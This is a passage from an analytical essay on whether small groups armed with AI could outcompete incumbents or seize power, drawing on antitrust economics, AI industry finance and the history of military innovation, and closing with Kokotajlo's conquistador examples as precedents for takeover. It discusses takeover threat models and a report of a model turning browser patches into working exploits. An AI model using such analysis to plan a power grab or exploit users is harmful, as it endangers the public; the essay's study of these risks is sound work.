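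The side with the better model does not always win, though. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A defender with a model six months more advanced could have written the fixes sooner, but an attacker could still have used the weaker model against users who had not installed them.

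## Whether incumbents can outspend, buy or copy small rivals

A lead of a few months helps a small group only if it can stay independent and in business for that long. An incumbent can prevent that by investing more, buying the group, hiring its staff, copying its product, or cutting it off from the chips, AI models or customers it depends on.

In May 2025, OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf, a Californian start-up that made an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion. In June, Anthropic, which by then sold its own coding tool, cut back Windsurf's access to its Claude models, saying it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's offer lapsed in July, and Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and about 40 of its researchers and engineers. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf's founders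 made a lot of money from these deals, but they did not go on to run a rival to Google.

### Why an incumbent might not respond

Incumbents sometimes let a small rival grow until it is too late to stop it. One reason, given in Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), is that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because part of the new profit replaces profit the monopolist was already making.

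Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a product that nobody else sells, and a better version would raise that to $150 million. The company would gain $50 million a year by inventing it. If a start-up launched the better version instead, competition might leave the start-up with $60 million and the company with $30 million. The start-up therefore has slightly more reason to invent it.

Once the start-up has its invention, though, the old company can make $150 million a year if it buys the invention or $30 million if it doesn't. It would therefore pay up to $120 million a year for an invention worth only $60 million to the start-up. Economists call this the efficiency effect, and it may make a company very keen to buy an invention that it was slow to develop itself.

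Arrow's argument applies to a monopolist who feels safe. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, stresses that a company that expects to lose its customers to a better product anyway has little to protect by not innovating. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that even a safe monopolist can have more reason than a competitor to develop a new product, provided the new product sells alongside the old one and is the better of the two.

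Clayton Christensen, a business professor at Harvard, argued instead in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that good managers miss some technologies because they listen to their best customers. Engineers at Seagate, which made disk drives for desktop computers, built working 3.5-inch drives in the mid-1980s. The new drives held less and cost more per megabyte than the 5.25-inch drives Seagate already sold. Its main customers didn't want them, so managers shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a new company, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, and the drives improved until desktop makers wanted them too.

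Christensen called a technology disruptive if it starts out worse by the usual measures, appeals to customers the incumbent doesn't care about, and later gets good enough for everyone else. He found that incumbents were usually quick to adopt technologies that gave their existing customers more of what they already valued.

Christensen's theory is less reliable than its fame suggests. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of his examples and reported in 2015 that only 9 per cent clearly fitted all the main parts of the theory. Seagate survived its mistake and bought Conner in 1996.

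Frontier AI no longer looks disruptive in Christensen's sense, because large customers are asking for better models and an incumbent that listens to them will invest. Before ChatGPT, when chatbots were still unreliable, Google was arguably in the position Christensen described. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build.

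A team that buys AI may do better serving customers nobody else wants. A market worth $3 million a year can provide a good living for five people, but it is too small to matter much to a company with $100 billion in revenue. This protects the team only while the market stays small, and a team in such a small market poses little threat to the incumbent.

### Buying a rival to shut it down

In 2013 the American drug company Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a possible competitor to its drug Acthar, which treats a rare form of epilepsy in infants. Questcor had a monopoly on that type of drug and never developed Synacthen. Its parent company later paid $100 million to settle the resulting antitrust case.

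Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tried to measure how often companies buy rivals to shut down their competing projects. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across about 25 years. Drug development suits such a study because each project's milestones are recorded whoever owns it. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition in the same way.

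Work on a project was 23.4 per cent less likely to continue after a sale if the buyer's business overlapped with it than if there was no overlap. The two groups of projects had progressed at similar rates before the sale, so the overlapping buyers don't seem to have been buying projects that were already failing. The difference was concentrated among buyers with few competitors and among those whose own patents had a long time left to run, which had the most profit to lose.

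Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether buyers made the acquisitions to get the scientists. Only 22 per cent of the inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive afterwards. Overlapping deals clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the US antitrust authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of all the acquisitions were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year.

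This is good evidence that killer acquisitions exist, but it also means that more than nine in ten purchases were not killer acquisitions. The researchers had to infer motives from what happened later, since companies rarely write down that they bought a drug to stop its development. They also point out that the prospect of selling to an incumbent may encourage people to start drug companies.

I would expect fewer killer acquisitions of teams that buy AI.

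Another team with the same AI can rebuild software that an incumbent has bought and shelved, whereas a patent can stop anyone else from making the same drug. An incumbent that paid $10 million to close one five-person software company might face three more the following year. Buying a frontier AI developer to shut it down would remove a much rarer kind of rival, but it would be extremely expensive and hard to hide from regulators.

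### How much more the largest firms can spend

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports the capital spending that the largest technology companies planned for 2026, most of it on data centres and equipment.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
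| Meta | up to $145 billion |

That totals about $740 billion, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, PitchBook (2026), which tracks private investment, estimated that the company had used $126.8 billion of capital in its history. Amazon alone planned to spend far more than that in a single year.

Not all of this spending works against small rivals, however. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to other firms, including AI developers. When Anthropic rents a data centre that Amazon built, Amazon's spending makes Anthropic stronger. A developer that could never afford to build its own data centres can still train frontier models if someone will rent to it.

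Even the largest companies are stretching their finances. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expected the seven largest AI firms to have more than $800 billion of debt by the end of the year. Their other possible obligations, such as long leases and guarantees, could exceed $3 trillion.

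An incumbent needs far less than these sums to outspend a team that buys AI. Suppose the five contract reviewers still pay $20 for each job. A large law firm could charge $15 and easily absorb a loss of $500,000 on 100,000 jobs, while the team ran out of money. But the firm could recover the loss only by raising its price later, and a new team could then enter as cheaply as the first one did.

### What investors in OpenAI and Anthropic got for their money

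Several of the largest incumbents invested in the leading AI developers instead of fighting them. The table shows the main arrangements. The OpenAI figures come from its October 2025 restructuring, and Anthropic's share figures from its last filings before it went public in November 2026.

| Investor | Stake | Formal control | What the developer gets or has promised to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in OpenAI | about 27% | OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board | $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services |
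| Amazon, in Anthropic | 14.7% | no votes | more than $100 billion of Amazon cloud services over ten years |
| Google, in Anthropic | 13.7% | no votes | use of up to a million Google chips |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* valued Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic at a combined $260 billion to $290 billion, at the share prices Anthropic was then proposing. Amazon also holds loans that would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent if it converted them all into shares. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* reports a ten-year cloud commitment, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an arrangement for Google's chips.

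Anthropic's founders kept formal control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven of them own only about a tenth of the company but jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It is meant to have five independent trustees, who are supposed to keep the company from pursuing profit alone. Amazon and Google have neither the founders' votes nor the trust's power over the board.

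Microsoft had little formal control over OpenAI in November 2023, although it had committed about $13 billion to the company. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only moments before announcing it. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Microsoft couldn't vote the board out, but it could afford to hire nearly the whole staff, and it already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology.

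OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf reportedly ran into trouble partly because the same licence would have given Microsoft, which sells a competing coding tool, access to Windsurf's technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, which seems about right.

Suppliers of computing power also have leverage, because an AI developer can't train models or serve customers without it. Barr described more than $100 billion of investment by cloud companies and chip makers as "circular financing", since the developers use much of the money to rent or buy computing power from the same investors. He noted that these sums are small for the investors but critical for the firms receiving them. Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г* describes one such deal from late 2025, in which Microsoft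 and Nvidia were to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

An AI company that rents computing capacity from several suppliers depends less on each one. Besides using Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, which has its own AI business, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI has also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. A supplier that owns part of its customer also has a reason not to cut it off. Google competes with Anthropic but owns part of it, and loses about $1.8 billion on paper for every $1 fall in Anthropic's share price.

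### Hiring the people and leaving the company

An incumbent that wants a small company's knowledge can hire the people who have it. In AI, large firms have often hired a small company's leaders and paid to license its technology at the same time, without buying the company.

Microsoft made one of the first of these licence-and-hire deals in March 2024. It paid about $650 million to Inflection, which had been building a chatbot to rival ChatGPT, and hired two of its three founders and most of its roughly 70 staff. That August, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence from the chatbot company Character.AI and rehired its founder, Noam Shazeer, along with some of his colleagues. Google had lost Shazeer by being too cautious in 2021. After returning, he became one of the leaders of its Gemini models.

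These deals are almost the reverse of the killer acquisitions that Cunningham and colleagues found, in which drug companies bought projects and mostly did without the inventors. Microsoft and Google hired the inventors without buying their companies. The effect on competition can still be similar. Inflection, for example, stopped trying to build frontier models and turned to selling AI to businesses.

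A licence-and-hire deal is also quicker than a merger and may escape the review that a merger would face. British regulators decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The European Commission also thought it was a merger, but dropped the case after a court limited its power to review deals that national authorities had no right to examine. Germany's competition office found that it could not act because Inflection did too little business in Germany. US authorities opened inquiries into the Inflection and Character.AI deals. None of these investigations had undone a deal by the end of 2025.

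The British and German decisions show why regulators struggle with small companies. A start-up may have hardly any customers when an incumbent hires its staff, so regulators have difficulty showing that competition has suffered, even if the start-up might have become a serious rival five years later.

Hiring away a rival's staff works best when a few people hold most of the rival's knowledge, so small teams are especially vulnerable. A five-person team that loses two people may lose its only expert in something essential, while a company with 5,000 employees can survive losing 40. But those people have to be willing to leave, and founders who already have billions, or who left an incumbent because they disliked how it behaved, may refuse almost any offer.

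### Copying the product and owning the customers

An incumbent can also copy a successful product and sell it to its existing customers. Microsoft launched Teams, its workplace chat program, in 2017, after the start-up Slack had shown how popular such a program could be. Microsoft included Teams in its Office subscriptions at no extra charge. By late 2019 Teams had about 20 million daily users, compared with Slack's 12 million, and Slack sold itself to the software company Salesforce in 2020.

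An incumbent with many existing customers can outsell a small rival that has a better product. Suppose only 20,000 people ever see a small team's AI program, and 10 per cent of them buy it. The team gets 2,000 customers. If the incumbent offers an inferior copy to its 5 million existing customers and only 2 per cent buy it, it still gets 100,000 buyers.

AI should make copying quicker, since if five people can write a program in a month with AI, five employees of a large firm can too. Firms that supply the AI have another advantage because they can see which uses of their models are growing fast. Anthropic sold Claude to the makers of several coding tools and then launched Claude Code, which competes with those tools. A small team can protect itself by switching to another supplier's model, as Windsurf partly did, but only as long as several companies offer good models.

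### Why Google caught up and Meta has not

Money alone does not put a company at the AI frontier. Google and Meta both have plenty, but only Google is there, with Gemini 4 among the strongest public models. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Meta's score does not cover its stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, so the actual gap may be somewhat smaller.

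After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group. It also offered some researchers from other companies pay packages reportedly worth $100 million or more.

Google had been building up expertise and equipment for longer. In 2014 it bought the London laboratory DeepMind, which had fewer than 100 employees, for a reported £400 million, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group. It has used AI chips of its own design since 2015. Meta also had a respected AI laboratory from 2013, but its head, Yann LeCun, doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. Most of the researchers behind Meta's first Llama model had left by 2025, and some of them helped found Mistral, a French competitor.

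Google and Meta also had different incentives. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business directly, and Shapiro would expect an incumbent in that position to stop protecting its old product. Google can also sell a better model through its cloud business. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and the model it uses to choose posts and adverts may not need to be the best in the world.

We can't tell from only two companies how much each difference mattered. Meta may also need more time, since it rebuilt its AI group only in mid-2025. But it hasn't caught up despite having more than a year, plenty of chips and the freedom to hire almost anyone. Money seems to get an incumbent close to the frontier fairly reliably, but not all the way there. Being close would be enough to beat a small team at almost all ordinary work.

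### Whether the winning developers are still small groups

Anthropic and OpenAI held off much richer companies by becoming very large. A few years before Anthropic went public, Amazon could have bought it several times over. In the week Anthropic went public, Amazon was worth $2.79 trillion and could not easily have bought it.

A small group can control a large company. If a simple majority of Anthropic's seven founders decides how to use their special share, four people can decide most shareholder votes at one of the world's most valuable companies, although the trust still chooses most of the board. Among older companies, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together control a majority at Alphabet. When a start-up competes with an incumbent, the contest can therefore be between two very small groups, each controlling a large organisation.

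How powerful small groups become depends partly on how much profit AI developers can keep. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, an April 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argued that a few developers might take most of the profit. He wrote that AI agents that write software had begun to bring in huge revenues, that most of the business was going to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up.

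Smith thought cybersecurity would strengthen the leaders further. If attackers use the best AI, defenders need AI that is at least as good, and neither side can safely use something cheaper. He expected the same in other contests, such as financial trading and lawsuits. He feared that, in the extreme case, a small number of people could end up with all the power in the world.

But customers who need the best AI will pay a high price only if they can't get it elsewhere. Suppose a bank would pay $50 million a year for the best defence, which costs $5 million to provide. A developer that is clearly ahead can charge nearly $50 million, but if two are level, they will undercut each other until the price falls towards $5 million. OpenAI roughly matched Fable 5.2 in eight days, which weakens Smith's argument unless the leading developers avoid competing on price or have too little compute to serve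 everyone.

Smith had suggested in December 2025 that AI might become an essential business with low profits, like airlines or solar power, and he still thought this possible. The economist Jason Furman had called competition at the frontier fierce. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises research by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, gives some evidence for that view. By October 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models.

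Korinek and Vipra expected pressure towards a market dominated by a few developers. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little, so a developer with many customers pays less for training per customer. The developer of a popular model also collects more data from its users, who may not bother to switch to a rival. AI that speeds up AI research might let the leading developer pull far ahead.

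### A few AI developers, or a few firms that use AI

Smith was writing about concentration among the companies that build AI. Concentration could also occur among the firms that use it, and either kind can occur without the other. In the contract-review market, a single AI supplier could take nearly all the gain while a hundred small firms went on doing the reviews. Or ten suppliers could sell AI at cost while one large law firm won most of the work because clients trusted its name.

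Federal Reserve Governor Barr said in a lecture at Yale in November 2026, published as *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026), that if AI developers keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that helps small businesses thrive, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports. He warned that otherwise large firms would be able to afford the best AI and keep growing, while smaller ones lost market share.

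Barr was describing a risk, not making a forecast. According to ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, he added that competition had kept access fairly broad so far, and that small businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. In an earlier speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) explained that the gap could keep widening because firms with less access to improving AI would see slower productivity growth year after year.

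Whether size helps depends a good deal on how firms pay for AI. Suppose an AI system cuts a firm's costs by 5 per cent. If the system costs a flat $1 million a year, a firm with costs of $100 million saves $5 million and gains $4 million after the fee, while a firm with costs of $2 million saves only $100,000 and would lose money by buying it. If the supplier charges for each use, both firms can benefit in proportion to their size. Developers mostly charge by use or by the number of staff who use the system, which helps small firms. But a firm must also organise its data, check its security and retrain its staff, and much of that costs nearly the same however large the firm is.

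Older evidence gives some support to Barr's worry. In a 2024 study that he cited in July, Tania Babina and colleagues found that US firms that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster, and that the gains were concentrated among firms that were already large. Firms then usually had to hire specialists and train AI on their own data. A small firm in 2026 can quickly rent a far better model, so the advantage of size may have shrunk, though larger competitors can rent that model too.

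## How large powers adopted new military technology

Like established companies, some armies and navies have been slow to exploit new technology. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but at first it wanted the aircraft mainly to spot targets for its battleships. Japan and the United States, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could attack on its own, and they overtook Britain. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, warns that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI.

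Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, has a general explanation of such cases, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that anyone who wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates.

### Money and the ability to change

Rich established powers should benefit most from an innovation that is expensive but lets an organisation carry on much as before. Newcomers have the advantage when an innovation is cheap but changes what the organisation does and whom it promotes, because fewer of their senior people owe their position to the old way of doing things. The table applies this to Horowitz's main cases.

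| Innovation | Cost | Change in the organisation | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern battle fleets | High | Limited | Rich naval powers, old and new |
| Aircraft carriers | High | Large | Very few navies |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high at first | Limited | Major powers, then some smaller ones |
| Suicide bombing | Low | Large | Mostly newer groups |

Aircraft carriers are difficult to operate even for a country that can afford them, because crews must launch and land aircraft at sea and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, most countries have not tried and prefer submarines and missiles that can sink a carrier. A weaker power may not need to match the leader's technology if it can find a cheaper way to make that technology dangerous to use.

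Suicide bombing is the only one of the four that a very small group can afford. But the group has to find people willing to kill themselves, and it loses whatever they knew. Horowitz thinks this explains why al-Qaeda adopted it while two older, previously successful groups, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not.

Horowitz's statistical evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. He compared 233 terrorist groups and found that more recently founded groups were more likely to use suicide attacks. Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors' Response*, point out that 18 of the 41 groups that used suicide attacks were founded after 11 September 2001, so they may have formed with that method in mind. Horowitz also counted a group's age up to 2006 even if it had broken up long before, so a group that existed only in 1983 would count as 23 years old.

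His data also don't show whether a group was unable to change or did not want to. Gilli and Gilli tried to allow for this by measuring how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, since ordinary attacks on such an enemy are harder. Horowitz's main variable then lost statistical significance in seven of nine tests. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, whose defences may have little to do with tanks. Neither measure is very good, so this case is weak evidence. Even if Horowitz is right, suicide bombing has given small groups a way to kill people, and governing them is much harder.

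### HMS Dreadnought

When HMS Dreadnought joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, it had ten 12-inch guns, while most battleships had four. Steam turbines also made it about three knots faster. Dreadnought made every older battleship obsolete, including those of Britain, which had more of them than any other country.

Britain could not safely delay building HMS Dreadnought, as Arrow's secure monopolist would have done, because other countries were pursuing similar ships. An Italian engineer had published the idea in 1903, and the US Congress had approved two such ships before Britain began building. Japan had already started one, though a shortage of big guns forced it to use smaller ones in most positions. If Britain had waited, it would probably have lost its old advantage anyway and started the new race behind its rivals.

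Germany's first dreadnought, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain's HMS Dreadnought. By then Britain had four dreadnoughts and three battlecruisers, which were faster and had similar guns but thinner armour. Horowitz's view, as reported in Strategic Studies Quarterly, is that the switch to dreadnoughts helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany had no large, out-of-date fleet to replace. But Germany still had to pay for the new ships, and Britain ordered eight in 1909 alone. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17.

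Daniel Kokotajlo used naval history to support his claim about 30-year technological leads. He considered a fleet obsolete if, roughly, a single ship of the new type could defeat it, and his examples included the Dreadnought.

The Dreadnought could not have done this. It carried about 80 shells for each of its big guns, or 800 in all. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, about 3 per cent of heavy shells hit their targets. At that rate, the Dreadnought would have scored about 24 hits before it ran out. The German battlecruiser Seydlitz was hit by about 20 heavy shells at Jutland and still got home. Older battleships were easier to sink, but 24 hits would probably have sunk only a few of them.

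Two encounters in the Black Sea came close to a real test of a newer warship against several older ones. In November 1914 the Goeben, a German-built battlecruiser with ten 11-inch guns, met five older Russian battleships and withdrew with damage after a short exchange of fire. It withdrew again when it met the Russian fleet the following May. The Goeben was fast enough to escape the old ships but not strong enough to beat them together.

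Kokotajlo's claim fits the first armoured warships better. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad Virginia destroyed two large wooden warships in an afternoon while their shot bounced off its sides. The Union's ironclad, the Monitor, arrived that night and fought the Virginia to a draw the next day.

### France in 1940

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 with fewer tanks than its opponents. The figures below come from the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser.

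| At the start of the campaign | Germany | France and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 2,439 | 4,204 |
| Artillery pieces | 7,378 | about 14,000 |
| Combat aircraft ready at the front | 2,589 | 1,453 |

German tanks were no better on average than Allied ones. About 60 per cent were light models armed with machine guns or a small cannon, and the standard German anti-tank gun could rarely penetrate the armour of France's heavy Char B1. Germany's clearest material advantage was in aircraft ready to fight, although France and Britain had many more elsewhere.

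Germany put its tanks into ten armoured divisions that had their own infantry, artillery and engineers, and gave the crews radios. France spread many of its tanks among the infantry, and most of them had no radio. In a typical French tank, the commander also had to load and fire the gun.

Seven of the ten German divisions went through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills where the French high command did not expect a major attack so soon. They began crossing the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best Allied forces, which had advanced into Belgium.

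Horowitz's 2018 article credits Germany's success in 1940 to blitzkrieg, a new way of combining tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft that both sides already had. He sees the same pattern in the nineteenth century, when every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together. Germany was also something of a newcomer to tank warfare in 1940, since the 1919 peace treaty had banned it from having tanks and cut its army to 100,000 men.

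Historians give organisation less credit than this suggests. Frieser argues that Germany had no settled blitzkrieg doctrine, and that commanders such as Heinz Guderian improvised the dash to the Channel, sometimes against orders. Robert Doughty blames a French doctrine of slow, centrally controlled battle, which left officers unable to react in time. Ernest May, in *Strange Victory* (2000), emphasises that French intelligence failed to recognise where the main attack would come.

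Better organisation helped Germany in 1940, but so did a risky plan and French mistakes. France had sent its strongest reserve army towards the Netherlands. If that army had been behind the Meuse, the same German divisions might have failed. By 1943 the Soviet and American armies had also learned to use massed tanks, radios and air support, and they had far more equipment. Germany had conquered most of Europe in those three years, but its opponents caught up before it could win the war.

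### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to dominate the world, partly because it had few bombs. US government figures put the stockpile at 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it took 39 men more than two days to assemble one of the early bombs, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them until 1948.

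Even a much larger attack might not have defeated the Soviet Union. In 1949 a US military committee studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It also thought Soviet troops could still advance into western Europe. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people.

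While the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, it had neither the troops to occupy the Soviet Union nor much wish to try. It had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million by 1947. A few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman's government did not adopt the idea. The bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of western Europe, though we can't know whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

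Espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. This fits with the Soviets having a lighter and more powerful design of their own ready for testing in 1951. Fuchs could not supply uranium or reactors, and getting those took much of the four years.

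The United States misjudged its lead in nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. A company that relies on secrecy to protect its AI could make the same mistake, since it can't see its rivals' unreleased models.

Nuclear weapons did not make countries equal after the American monopoly ended. Horowitz argues that their cost widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else, although that cost fell as more scientists gained experience. Many countries that could have built them relied on American protection instead. But even a crude bomb is enormously powerful, so a country that develops one late still gets much of the benefit, unlike a country that builds a battleship ten years out of date.

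### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

AI has thousands of uses outside war, whereas battleships and bombs have few. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies technologies like AI, which economists call general-purpose technologies. They keep improving, have many uses across the economy and make other technologies more useful. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples.

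Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most, whoever invented it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues discuss his cases in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025). Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity by spreading machine tools through its factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms used computers in many more industries. In Ding's view, the winner needs a broad supply of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. He does not claim to explain everything about a great power's rise. In a 2025 ECIPE podcast, he said his question about Britain was how technology made its economy so productive.

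*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares how Britain and Russia used electricity in war. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But it had no leading electrical companies and few trained electricians, and it depended on imported parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned its marching orders from poorly protected messages and captured about 100,000 men.

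Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills, to check whether Russia was bad at adopting anything new. Russia came far closer to matching Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric ones before the war. This makes their explanation more convincing, although they acknowledge that one case cannot establish a general rule.

The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but factories did not get the full benefit of electricity until the 1920s, after they had changed their layouts. The US Navy took about 15 years to make full use of radio. Part of the delay came from the sort of resistance Horowitz would expect, as senior officers feared that orders from land would weaken their authority at sea.

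Daniel Drezner, a roundtable contributor, objects that Ding's theory is of little use in advance, because people recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread. Ding replies that patent records can give an early indication. David Kang argues that Japan failed to catch up because it had far fewer people. Population helps explain the total size of Japan's economy, but it doesn't explain why computers raised productivity less there.

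The best objection to applying Ding's theory to AI comes from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who ask whether AI might replace workers so quickly that it drives its own spread. Electricity had to wait for people to train as electricians, but an AI system that can install software, reorganise a firm's data and train the staff would remove part of the delay on which Ding's theory depends. Ding's reply in the roundtable does not address this objection. Officials and managers could still slow the spread of AI, as the navy's officers slowed radio, but a shortage of engineers might not.

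### What the theories predict for AI

Horowitz's 2018 article forecasts that if armies can adapt commercial AI, military AI will spread quickly and no country will keep a lead for long. If the important systems have only military uses, or if computing power costs too much for most countries, the leaders will keep their advantage for longer. These forecasts are about AI built for specific tasks. Horowitz also thought it unlikely that one country would get far enough ahead in artificial general intelligence to secure its position before others caught up.

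Ding and Dafoe disagree with the first forecast. They think AI's commercial origins mainly help armies that can draw on a strong domestic AI industry. Weaker countries may stay behind even when they can get the same software, just as buying one dynamo was not enough to electrify an army. They also suggested that AI's largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable. That now looks slow, because AI agents already do several hours of skilled technical work unaided, and the need for skilled work was one of the things that delayed electrification.

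Both theories predict that organisations will hinder the adoption of new technology. Horowitz notes that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, was hesitant about drones, and that the US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land on a carrier by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he still expects AI's effect on nuclear risk to depend more on psychology and organisational behaviour than on the technology itself. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) similarly argues that the military advantages of developing general AI first are easy to overstate.

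Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, and that American policy focuses too much on stopping inventions from leaking. If he is right, a company or a few officials who kept the best AI to themselves would give up the broad productivity gains that made Britain and the United States powerful. They would need an AI that could replace much of the surrounding economy, or a plan that succeeded before they needed that economy.

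### When newcomers win

Newcomers do best when an innovation is cheap, when established organisations would have to reorganise to use it, and when it can decide a conflict before they finish reorganising. Incumbents have the advantage when an innovation is expensive or needs skills and suppliers from across the economy. A lead lasts longer if rivals can't learn the method by watching or stealing it. A weapon that can destroy an enemy but not occupy its territory may bring much less power than its owner expects.

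Expensive weapons have not always favoured the richest countries. The Dreadnought gave Germany a chance to gain on Britain's richer navy, and Britain invented the aircraft carrier but then fell behind. The Soviet Union was poor and badly damaged by war in 1945, but it built an atomic bomb in four years because its government could put enormous resources into one project. North Korea, which is much poorer, tested its first in 2006. A government's willingness to concentrate its resources can therefore matter more than its total wealth.

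AI that anyone can buy should help newcomers, while the high cost of building frontier AI should help incumbents. But the newcomers in these cases were much larger than those in most arguments about AI. Germany, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of millions of people and a government that could tax them. The Spanish conquistadors are the usual example of a few hundred people taking over an empire.

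## How small forces conquered large empires

In 1519 the Spaniard Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and two years later the capital of the Aztec empire surrendered. Daniel Kokotajlo used this conquest and two others in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, to argue against the view that nobody could take over the world without first becoming stronger than the rest of it combined.

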